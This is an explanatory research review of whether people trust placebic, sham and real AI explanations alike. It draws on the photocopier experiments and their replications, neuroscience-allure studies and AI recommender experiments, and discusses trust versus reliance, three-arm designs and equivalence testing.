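# Do people trust placebo explanations from AI systems as much as real ones?

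## What a placebo explanation is and how trust in it is measured

In this report, an explanation is anything shown with an AI system's output that is presented as the reason for it. Examples include a sentence about why a bank's system refused a loan, a highlighted part of a scan that supposedly drove a medical system's diagnosis, and the steps a chatbot writes out before it answers. A placebo explanation, or placebic explanation, has the form of a reason but adds no information about the decision. The name comes from medicine, where a sugar pill looks like a drug but contains none.

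When asked, people often say they trust placebo explanations as much as real ones. In several experiments they rated empty explanations about as highly as informative ones, though in others they noticed the difference. Ratings don't fully measure trust, because a person can like an explanation and ignore it, or distrust a system and follow it anyway. What people do when the system is wrong matters more, but far fewer experiments have tested that with placebo explanations. Research on empty explanations is older than modern AI. Ellen Langer and colleagues tested empty reasons on people at a photocopier in 1978, and Malin Eiband and colleagues adapted the test for an AI recommender in 2019.

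### Placebic, sham and misleading explanations

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan because the applicant's existing debts take up 45% of her income. A real explanation would give her that fact. A placebo explanation might read: "The system assessed your application and found that it did not meet the requirements for approval." This is true of every refusal, and she already knew she had been turned down.

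A sham explanation looks specific but is randomly generated, made up or copied from another case. For example, an applicant might be told "Refused because you changed jobs twice last year" when that reason came from a different applicant's file.

A misleading explanation isn't a placebo, because its content is an argument for a false conclusion. Suppose the refusal was a mistake and the applicant could easily repay. The bank's loan officer reads, "Her income fell by a third in March, so she is unlikely to keep up the payments." The text leaves out that she took unpaid leave that month. An officer who believes it is persuaded by the argument, not by the mere presence of a reason.

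Researchers do not always distinguish placebic explanations from random, misleading or false ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) does, and treats the other three as generally unsuitable baselines. Participants learned to pick the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. In one placebic text, they read that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". In the real counterpart, they read that this person would live long and should therefore file late to get larger monthly payments. Another placebic text listed factors that matter, such as age and lifespan, but it was empty because the screen already showed them, so whether an explanation is empty depends on what the reader already knows.

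A placebo explanation also differs from a placebo AI, because the system giving the explanation can be real. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles when no AI was running. This belief raised people's expectations of their own performance.

### Faithful and plausible

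An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. They wrote that this may be the worst case, because the judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. The sham loan explanation is likewise plausible but unfaithful. The placebic one is harder to call unfaithful because it makes almost no claim about the decision that could be false.

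Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Checking whether users make better decisions does not settle the question either. In an example Jacovi and Goldberg invented, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with these highlights because the nicer-looking ones go with right answers, yet the highlights have no connection to how the model decided.

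The problem is more pressing with language models because they write fluent reasons for anything. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that current research and training favour explanations that sound right over ones that are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and the proxies they use can give different results across tasks and models. A "real" explanation in a study usually means an informative one, or one the system actually produced, but not necessarily one that has been shown to be faithful.

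### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the output, such as accepting it or changing an answer to match it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may report high trust in a system only because it tends to agree with them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people rely on a system they don't much trust in order to save time or reduce their workload.

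In their literature review *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was on average quite low. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a moderate positive pooled correlation of 0.425 between trust in the system and following its advice, but negative correlations within each of its groups. Both results can be true only if the groups differed a good deal from one another, so the pooled correlation is weak support for using trust as a stand-in for behaviour.

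Trust questionnaires also have problems. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski et al., 2024) tested the most common one on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI at work. The questionnaire was meant to measure trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but the answers fit better when the two were treated as separate factors. A low trust score therefore need not mean that a person actively distrusts the system. Better-tested scales exist, including one with only three items, but *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) warns that a trust score alone, high or low, cannot show that a person has good judgment.

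### Accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones

Behaviour needs two numbers. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, written P(accept | AI wrong). Correct reliance is the share of right outputs that they accept, P(accept | AI right). If the system is right a fraction *a* of the time, then

overall acceptance = *a* × P(accept | AI right) + (1 − *a*) × P(accept | AI wrong).

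Very different behaviour can produce the same total. Here are some invented figures for a system that is right half the time:

| | Accept when AI is right | Accept when AI is wrong | Accept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Explanation B | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Explanation C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Explanations A, B and C each raise overall acceptance by ten points. A makes people accept the AI's answers more often, whether right or wrong. B helps them recognise right answers, and C leaves them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. A study that reports only how often people agreed with the AI would give all three the same score. Raees and Papangelis make this objection to two common measures, the agreement rate and the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer.

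Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, puts the distinction into two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. With Z as the function that turns a rate into a position on the normal curve,

sensitivity = Z(P(accept | AI right)) − Z(P(accept | AI wrong))

criterion = −½ × [Z(P(accept | AI right)) + Z(P(accept | AI wrong))].

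Sensitivity is only slightly higher under A than with no explanation (0.59 versus 0.52), while the criterion drops from −0.26 to −0.55. Under B, sensitivity rises to 1.28.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found something like pattern A in an experiment with 290 people. AI recommendations lowered people's threshold for evidence, with or without an explanation, and had no significant effect on their sensitivity. Participants judged whether a set of words contained a theme, not whether the AI was wrong, so the result applies to catching AI errors only by analogy.

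Some researchers measure the share of accepted answers that were wrong, rather than overreliance, which is the share of wrong answers that were accepted. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. People given no explanation accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those given an explanation arguing that the answer was correct accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Overreliance rose, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 47.3% to 43.9%, because acceptance of right answers rose more. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so the rise in overreliance amounts to about four judgments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong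 also depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything has an overreliance of 100%, but only 5% of the approved answers are wrong.

Calling every accepted error overreliance is arguably unfair, because it is sensible to follow an adviser who is usually better than you, even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore separates reliance judged by outcome from reliance judged by strategy, which depends on whether the AI was expected to do better than the person. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) count reliance only where the person and the AI disagree. They separate losses from following the AI too often or too seldom from losses from following it on the wrong cases. The objection matters when assigning blame to individuals. The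 simple rates are still adequate for comparing explanations, as long as both are reported, since a reviewer's purpose is to stop wrong outputs.

Both rates assume that an output is either right or wrong and that people either accept it or don't. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that much of what language models produce doesn't fit these assumptions. For example, a user may keep one paragraph of an answer, drop another and ask for a third.

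### The three-arm design

Comparing a real explanation with none cannot show whether the content affected people's trust, because seeing a paragraph of confident text may have been enough to change it. Medical trials deal with the same problem by giving some patients a dummy pill. The equivalent here is to randomly assign people to three groups, or arms, that get no explanation, a placebic one, or a real one. The difference in trust between the placebic and no-explanation arms is the presence effect, and the difference between the real and placebic arms is the content effect.

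Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers with no explanation, 60% with a placebic one and 62% with a real one. The presence effect is 10 points and the content effect is 2. Without the placebic arm, researchers would have found a 12-point rise and attributed it to the explanation's content, even though an empty explanation produces 10 of those points. Because the answers are wrong, the extra 2 points mean that the real content led people to make slightly more mistakes.

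A useful explanation should lower acceptance of wrong answers and raise acceptance of right ones. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers with no explanation, 60% with a placebo, and 45% with a better explanation. The better explanation lowers acceptance by 5 points compared with no explanation and by 15 points compared with the placebo. The second difference is larger because the content also had to offset the 10-point increase caused by the mere presence of an explanation.

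Subtracting trust in the placebic explanation from trust in the real one isolates the effect of content only if the two texts match in length, layout and tone. Otherwise the "content effect" also includes the effect of, say, a longer paragraph. Replacing the placebic explanation with a sham one, whose specifics are false, tests whether it matters that the specifics are true. A reader who can't check them may respond to the real and sham explanations in the same way.

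Shymanski and colleagues compared real explanations, placebic explanations and no explanation, with 63 people in each arm. After practising, participants chose pension ages on their own, and the researchers measured how many years off they were. The average error was 2.87 years with no explanation, 3.05 with placebic explanations and 2.52 with real ones, so the real explanations clearly worked better than the placebic ones. The test measured learning rather than reliance, since everyone saw the correct answer after each practice attempt.

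Studies like this are uncommon. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019. Seventeen included explanations, and only two varied how well the explanation matched the model.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

To claim that people trust placebos as much as real explanations is to claim that the content effect is close to zero. Researchers often support this claim by reporting no significant difference between the two arms. But a significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and data from a small or noisy study will usually be unsurprising whether or not a difference exists.

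Suppose the 60% and 62% above each come from 200 independent judgments. The difference is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +12 points, so the data are compatible with a content effect as large as the presence effect.

An equivalence test presumes that the arms differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before looking at the data, researchers set a bound, the smallest difference they would care about. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the true difference is at or above the upper bound and one of whether it is at or below the lower bound. They call the arms equivalent only if they can reject both possibilities. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds. With a bound of 5 points, the 200-judgment study fails, since its interval runs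 from about −6 to +10. With 2,000 judgments per arm, the interval shrinks to between −0.5 and 4.5, and the arms count as equivalent. With 10,000, the same 2-point difference would be both statistically significant and equivalent within the bound, meaning the effect is real but too small to matter by the standard chosen beforehand. Researchers need to justify their bound because a wide one makes equivalence easy to find.

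Shymanski and colleagues applied an equivalence test to their ratings, with a bound of half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent between placebic and real explanations, though only just (p = .048). The test did not show equivalence for satisfaction with the practice session or for people's ratings of how much the explanations had helped them understand. For the ratings of understanding, the ordinary test found no significant difference either (p = .091). They report in their abstract that users found the two kinds equally satisfying, but the test supports this for only one of the three ratings. The study's 126 participants were too few to tell whether people felt that the real explanations explained more.

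## Empty reasons between people: the photocopier experiment and its replications

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people weigh the reasons others give them or only notice that there is a reason. Their subjects were 120 adults using a library photocopier at the City University of New York. As each person was about to pay for copies, an experimenter asked to go first.

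The experimenter asked each person, "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?", or the same question with 20 pages. One group heard only this request. For another group the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", which is an empty reason, since everyone who uses a copier has to make copies. The remaining people heard "because I'm in a rush", which told them something about the experimenter. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

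Langer and colleagues expected people to follow a script, a learned routine for a familiar situation. They wrote this one as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". Someone following it agrees to a request that comes with a reason, without considering whether the reason is any good. An empty reason should then work as well as a real one, and both should work better than none. If people do consider the reason, an empty one should work no better than none, because it adds no information. The researchers also expected people to stop following the script when the favour was large, because they would have more time to lose and so a motive to pay attention.

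These are the shares of people who agreed:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| Both together | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

For small favours, an empty reason raised compliance by 33 points (the presence effect), and a real reason raised it by less than one point more (the content effect), as the researchers had predicted. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference, while the real one added 18 points.

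Langer and colleagues also ran two experiments with written requests. In one, they mailed a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and to 40 people from the Manhattan phone book. Some cover letters followed the style the researchers thought was usual for business mail (a signed request or an unsigned demand), and others did not. Doctors returned 55% of the surveys that came with a usual letter and 32% of the rest. The people from the phone book returned fewer of the surveys with a usual letter (20%) than of the others (37%). The researchers suggested afterwards that office workers were used to a different style.

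In the other experiment, 40 secretaries received a memo that asked them only to return it to a room that didn't exist. Some of the memos were unsigned requests, the most common style among old memos the researchers had collected from wastepaper baskets. Of the 10 secretaries who received this style, 9 complied, compared with 18 of the 30 who received other styles. That difference is significant only on a one-sided test. Neither experiment compared an empty reason with a real one, so they show at most that a familiar format can get people to act on a senseless message.

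### How much 120 people can show

The famous difference, 93% against 60%, comes from just 30 people. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 15 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 15) ≈ 0.14,

so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 61 points. If one more person had refused after hearing the empty reason, the interval would have included zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, worked out the same standard error and then combined the small and large favours. Overall, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, so chance could easily have produced the whole difference.

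For AI explanations, the more important claim is that the empty reason worked as well as the real one. The two rates were almost identical, but with groups of 15 and 16 people, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about −17 to +18 points. There was also little room for a difference, because all but one person given the empty reason agreed, so even a perfect reason could have raised agreement by only 7 points. If about 90% of people agree under each wording, an experiment would need roughly 600 people per wording to have an 80% chance of showing that the two are equivalent within 5 points.

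The evidence that people paid more attention to large favours is weaker still. The contrast between the real reason and the other two wordings missed significance (F = 2.83, p between .05 and .10). Gelman estimated that the empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, but with a standard error of 19, which is compatible with no difference. Langer and colleagues report the overall effect of wording as p < .05, but their F value of 3.02 gives p = .053.

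The procedure could also have introduced bias. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses and ran half the sessions. The wording was random, but the size of the favour depended partly on how many pages the other person had brought, which the experimenter counted only after hearing their answer. People who received "small" requests therefore tended to have bigger copying jobs, and may have differed in other ways.

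Of the 25 people who heard an empty reason for a large favour, 19 refused. Popular retellings mostly leave out the large favours. Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation.

### Folkes's objection and the replications

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, argued that people do listen to the reason. Three of Folkes's four studies took place at photocopiers. In Study 1, with 82 people, experimenters gave either a reason within their control ("because I don't want to wait") or one outside it ("because I feel really sick"). People agreed less often when the reason was not wanting to wait. Both sentences have the form of a reason, so people following the script would have treated them alike.

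Studies 2 and 3, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the kinds of request Langer and colleagues used. The controllable reasons again did worse, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. In Study 4, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and the pattern of their answers suggested careful processing.

Study 1 shows that content can matter, which is a real problem for the simplest form of the script. But "I don't want to wait" is a poor reason rather than an empty one, because it tells the listener that the stranger is merely impatient. That may be worse than telling them nothing. The failed replications are weaker evidence because both had smaller samples than the original, which was already too small.

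Langer and colleagues replied that these results didn't change their position that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." Gelman, who quotes the reply, points out that this is a much weaker claim than most readers took from the experiment. That claim is also very hard to refute unless one specifies beforehand when people will be mindful. The photocopier experiment tested only one such condition, the size of the favour.

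Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the pattern of compliance but argued that compliance is the wrong measure of mindlessness. They reported signs of thought in situations that supposedly encourage people not to think. Their objection to the measure seems right, because someone who lets a stranger copy five pages may have considered the request and decided that refusing would be petty. Langer and colleagues had already acknowledged that people might have been thinking about something other than the reason.

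Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, reviewed other replication attempts and converted the results to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. Giving a reason when asking for a small favour had an effect of 0.87 in the original experiment. In the closest replication they found, by Key and colleagues (2009), the effects were 0.67 for empty reasons and 0.69 for real ones, each compared with no reason, after 34 of the 163 participants were excluded.

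Looser replications found smaller effects. Slugoski's 1995 study found an effect of 0.15 for requests that people saw as small and 0.21 for those they saw as large, which does not support the idea that reasons matter only when the favour is small. A 1998 study by Pollock and colleagues found an effect of 0.22 or 0.43, depending on whether one includes an extra persuasion group. In Folkes's studies, the reasons taken together had practically no effect (−0.03).

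Heino and colleagues also ran a trial in which 280 Finnish vocational students received daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. About half the students got messages that included a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The median wearing time was 4,808 minutes with reasons and 4,909 without, and an equivalence test ruled out effects larger than about 0.3 in either direction. The students had already agreed to wear the monitor, and some may not have read the messages, so the trial is a weak test of what happens when a stranger asks for a favour. But it counts against the popular belief that the word "because" is persuasive by itself.

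An empty reason probably makes people somewhat more willing to grant a small favour, though likely by less than the 33 percentage points in the original experiment. We don't yet know whether it works as well as a real reason. Key and colleagues' replication suggests that it might, but it had 129 participants divided among at least three wordings, far too few to show that the two work equally well.

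### Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations

In another group of experiments, people judged explanations, which is closer to what users of AI do. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people descriptions of well-established psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked them to rate how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to +3. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. The researchers also added irrelevant neuroscience to some explanations of each kind.

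One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble seeing things from someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The version with neuroscience also included the claim that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

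Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* that all three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who liked good explanations less when neuroscience was added.

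The bad explanations were placebic, so the difference between good and bad ratings is a content effect on satisfaction. Good explanations averaged 0.88 and bad ones −0.28, a difference of 1.16 points. Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online version with 430 people and found a smaller effect, with averages of 0.89 and 0.20. So people did notice when an explanation was empty, although even some experienced neuroscientists gave empty explanations two or three points out of three. These experiments had no group without an explanation, so they can't show a presence effect.

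In the online study, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise and lowered them among experts. Ratings also varied about as much from one finding to another as they did between good and bad explanations. For over a decade, Väth and colleagues had also used the example about overestimating others' knowledge as a classroom exercise, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 but barely changed that of the bad one, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. Researchers who tested only this example would have concluded that irrelevant neuroscience lowers ratings.

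Most of the wider evidence supports the original result. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when mock jurors reached a verdict, another gap between ratings and decisions.

Part of the appeal may come from length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked 322 people to judge explanations and found that longer ones were more satisfying. But Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which neuroscience had an effect that length did not explain.

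Brain images seem to add much less to an explanation's appeal than text about neuroscience does. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that people preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, but adding a brain image made no further difference. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, repeated an earlier experiment on brain images ten times with nearly 2,000 people and found that the images had little or no effect.

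Readers' existing opinions also matter. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a hypothetical neuroscience study. Readers judged the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and rated the same study poorly when it didn't.

### From favours to AI outputs

The photocopier experiment gave AI researchers a useful method, keeping the request the same while changing only the reason, but its results are a much poorer guide to how people respond to AI explanations. Someone who lets a stranger go first loses a few minutes but hasn't made an error, whereas a reviewer who accepts an AI system's answer may be accepting a mistake. Refusing a stranger who is standing next to you is also more awkward than rejecting a loan recommendation on a screen.

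The idea of a script may apply better to AI explanations. Langer and colleagues thought that the more often people repeat an activity, the more it follows a script. Someone who reads a hundred AI rationales a day in the same format would probably fit this description better than the people at the copier, who heard only one request.

Langer and colleagues expected people at the copier to listen to the reason when the favour was large, because agreeing meant a longer wait. This prediction is harder to apply to people reviewing an AI system's output, because agreeing usually takes them less effort than checking. A difficult case could therefore make a reviewer less likely to examine the reason, even if people at a photocopier do pay more attention when a stranger has 20 pages.

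The neuroscience experiments are closer to AI explanations, but they used well-established psychological findings, so participants had no false claims to catch. People could often tell an informative explanation from an empty one when a researcher asked them to rate explanations. But a reviewer with a queue of cases has to decide whether the AI's output is right, and may never assess the quality of the explanation.

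## Uninformative and invented explanations from AI systems

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, ten in each of three groups, used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. She liked salad least and preferred to avoid it if this didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. The app was a mock-up with no working AI.

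One group saw no explanations, another saw placebic ones, and a third saw real ones. One placebic explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." In the same place, the third group read that "the algorithm calculates the need for calories and nutritional values" and makes a plan from the results. The real explanations also showed how certain the system was of a recommendation. Some placebic explanations barely differed from the real ones. When the app asked for a diet goal, the placebic reason was that the algorithm could then adjust the plan, and the real reason was that it could take the goal into account for the plan and its nutritional values.

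Afterwards, participants rated statements about the app on a five-point scale. These are their answers to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations":

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Placebic explanation | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Real explanation | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the ten people with placebic explanations agreed, compared with two of the ten without explanations, which is a big difference even for groups this small. Eiband and colleagues reported only counts and medians, without significance tests, and concluded that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to real ones. But twice as many people strongly agreed when the explanations were real. Chance could easily account for that difference of three people, but groups of ten are far too small to show that the two kinds of explanation work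 equally well.

Nobody in the group without explanations picked the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. The placebic text may have led people to override the mother's wishes because it contained some relevant information. It claimed that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", then gave the empty reason that the algorithm had calculated this. The claim mattered because the mother was willing to eat salad if the alternatives would set back her progress too much. The group without explanations knew only that the app recommended the salad.

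All four people who chose the salad after placebic explanations said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three of the six who refused it said they knew the algorithm promised a better result. So the promise of a better result, rather than the mere presence of a reason, may have changed people's choices. The difference between none and four out of ten is also weak evidence, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time.

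The real explanations included the same claim, which makes comparing them with the placebic ones fairer. Four people in each group chose the salad, though those given real explanations said they chose it because the system was highly certain. Neither choice was a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether placebic explanations make people accept wrong outputs.

Eiband and colleagues recommended that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. They also suggested that designers could show new users a placebic explanation until the system had enough information to give a real one.

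### Pension ages and chess puzzles

The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues is a much stronger test, because it was larger and the task had right answers. Participants had seven and a half minutes for ten practice scenarios, in which an AI agent gave explanations to two of the groups. They then made 18 choices in ten new scenarios without explanations. Each choice could earn a bonus, which fell by a quarter of the full amount for each year of error and reached zero at four years.

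| | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 | 11% |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 | 9% |
| Real explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 | 15% |

People who had seen real explanations also earned larger bonuses than those who had seen placebic ones (p = .0075) or none (p = .036). Their errors were significantly smaller than the placebic group's (p = .0025), but not significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations (p = .073).

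Placebic explanations had little or no effect on learning. People who read them had test results equivalent to those of people who read no explanation, to within half a year of error and a tenth of the maximum bonus. An empty explanation can't teach anyone about pensions, but it might have made people careless by giving them a false sense of understanding. If so, it did little harm to their results.

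The ratings are harder to interpret. Real and placebic explanations were equivalent only on satisfaction with the agent. That rating was based on three statements, none of them about trust: enjoying the agent, enjoying working with it and being satisfied with its explanations.

The ratings of how much the explanations helped were inconclusive. Based on the test statistics, real explanations scored about 0.44 points higher (95% confidence interval roughly −0.1 to 1.0), so people may well have noticed that the real explanations were more useful.

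People also did not like an empty explanation better than none, although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that they would. The practice session was the only thing all three groups rated, and the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied with it than the group without explanations (p = .61). The researchers thought that other pleasant features of the website might have left little room for improvement. The ratings may also have been similar because participants rated how well practice had prepared them for the test, and everyone had seen the correct answers while practising.

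Participants gave these ratings after the test, when they had already seen how much money each answer had earned them. The larger their errors, the less satisfied they were with the practice session (r = −0.39) and the less they felt the explanations had helped (r = −0.32). They were probably rating their own performance as well as the explanations.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had earlier made the same comparison with chess puzzles. Online workers practised two tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (attacking a piece that shields a more valuable one). When they made a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. One placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which the workers already knew because the agent had recommended the move. The real explanation for the same puzzle was "This forks the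 king and rook with your pawn".

The researchers scored each attempt with the formula 1/√(moves × seconds), which rewards people for finishing quickly and with few mistakes. The average scores were:

| | Practice, with the agent | Test, without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Real explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, people did significantly better with placebic explanations than with none (p = .024). In the test, people who had seen placebic explanations did significantly worse than those who had seen real ones (p = .024). Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the placebic explanations gave people confidence in the agent, and therefore in themselves. If people followed the agent more readily, the mere presence of an explanation would have affected their behaviour. But the agent always recommended the right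 move, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed a wrong recommendation.

The comparison of test scores also covers only attempts that went reasonably well, because the researchers dropped any puzzle that someone didn't finish, spent more than five minutes on or made more than ten mistakes in. This left 208 of the 371 test attempts, by 70 of the 97 people.

Shymanski and colleagues did not find that explanations increased user satisfaction, although they claim in the abstract to have shown that most explanations will do so regardless of quality. Among the 96 people who answered the survey, the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session (p = .50) or the agent (p = .85). If anything, people without explanations seemed slightly more satisfied. The researchers acknowledge later that the data did not support their hypothesis,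 and suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, since most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

### Students who noticed the explanation was empty

*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert, 2022) tested 37 students aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a website that recommends mathematics exercises. One group saw a placebo explanation, which said that an exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Another group saw a real explanation, which said that the exercise matched the student's level, estimated how many attempts the student would need, and charted how many other students had needed. A third group saw only that Wiski recommended the exercise.

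The students answered a trust questionnaire after five exercises. Those who saw real explanations had a higher combined trust score than those who saw placebic explanations (p = .013) or none (p = .014). Placebic explanations made no significant difference to any of the ratings, and the students who saw them gave the lowest median ratings for the website's competence and integrity. By contrast, Eiband and colleagues had found that trust ratings for placebic explanations were much closer to those for real explanations than to those for none.

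How the researchers measured trust partly explains this. Their combined score included perceived transparency, which is bound to rise when a website gives real explanations. But transparency ratings correlated only weakly (0.16) with how much students said they trusted the recommendations. When the researchers asked about trust in a single question, real explanations had no significant advantage over either alternative, and trust tended to be higher with the placebic ones.

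Several students noticed that the placebo explanation was uninformative. One complained that Wiski just says the algorithm calculated it, and another wanted a fuller account of why the exercise was a good choice. But one student wrote, "Wiski says that the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm". Two students who received no explanations believed they had.

Ooge and colleagues also logged which exercises the students chose. Students without explanations accepted fewer recommendations than those with real explanations (p = .007) or placebic ones (p = .039). Placebic explanations may therefore have made students more likely to follow the recommendations, even though they didn't raise reported trust. The evidence for this effect is weak, because it comes from a one-sided test on 25 students, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .08. The stakes were also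 low, since a badly chosen exercise would waste only a few minutes.

Ooge and colleagues advise against using placebic explanations as placeholders, because they may make a website seem less honest. Their only evidence is the low integrity rating, which did not differ significantly from the rating without explanations (p = .14). They do agree that placebic explanations are a useful baseline for research.

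### Who made the decision and who reads the reason

A placebo explanation may have more effect when people think a human is responsible for the decision. Liu (2021), in *In AI We Trust?*, had 491 people use a website that supposedly detected fake news or assessed personality. Liu told some that the AI followed rules made by humans, and others that it had learned its rules from data. Participants received no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one.

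People trusted the AI less when its rules were machine-learned, and felt more uncertain about its decisions. Liu attributes this to weaker social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. Explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust, but in different ways for the two kinds of AI. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary of the study, placebic explanations had these benefits only when people connected them with humans.

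Lee and colleagues (2022) studied how much bias people perceived in moderators of online comments. Shymanski and colleagues report that placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but did not have this effect for AI moderators.

These results fit the idea that giving a reason is a courtesy. A person who offers even a useless reason shows that they feel they owe you one. People may not see an algorithm's reasons this way, in which case the photocopier experiment would overstate the effect of empty reasons from AI. But Eiband and colleagues' participants said they trusted the app much more when it gave placebic explanations, even though these constantly mentioned "the algorithm". The promise of better results may partly explain this.

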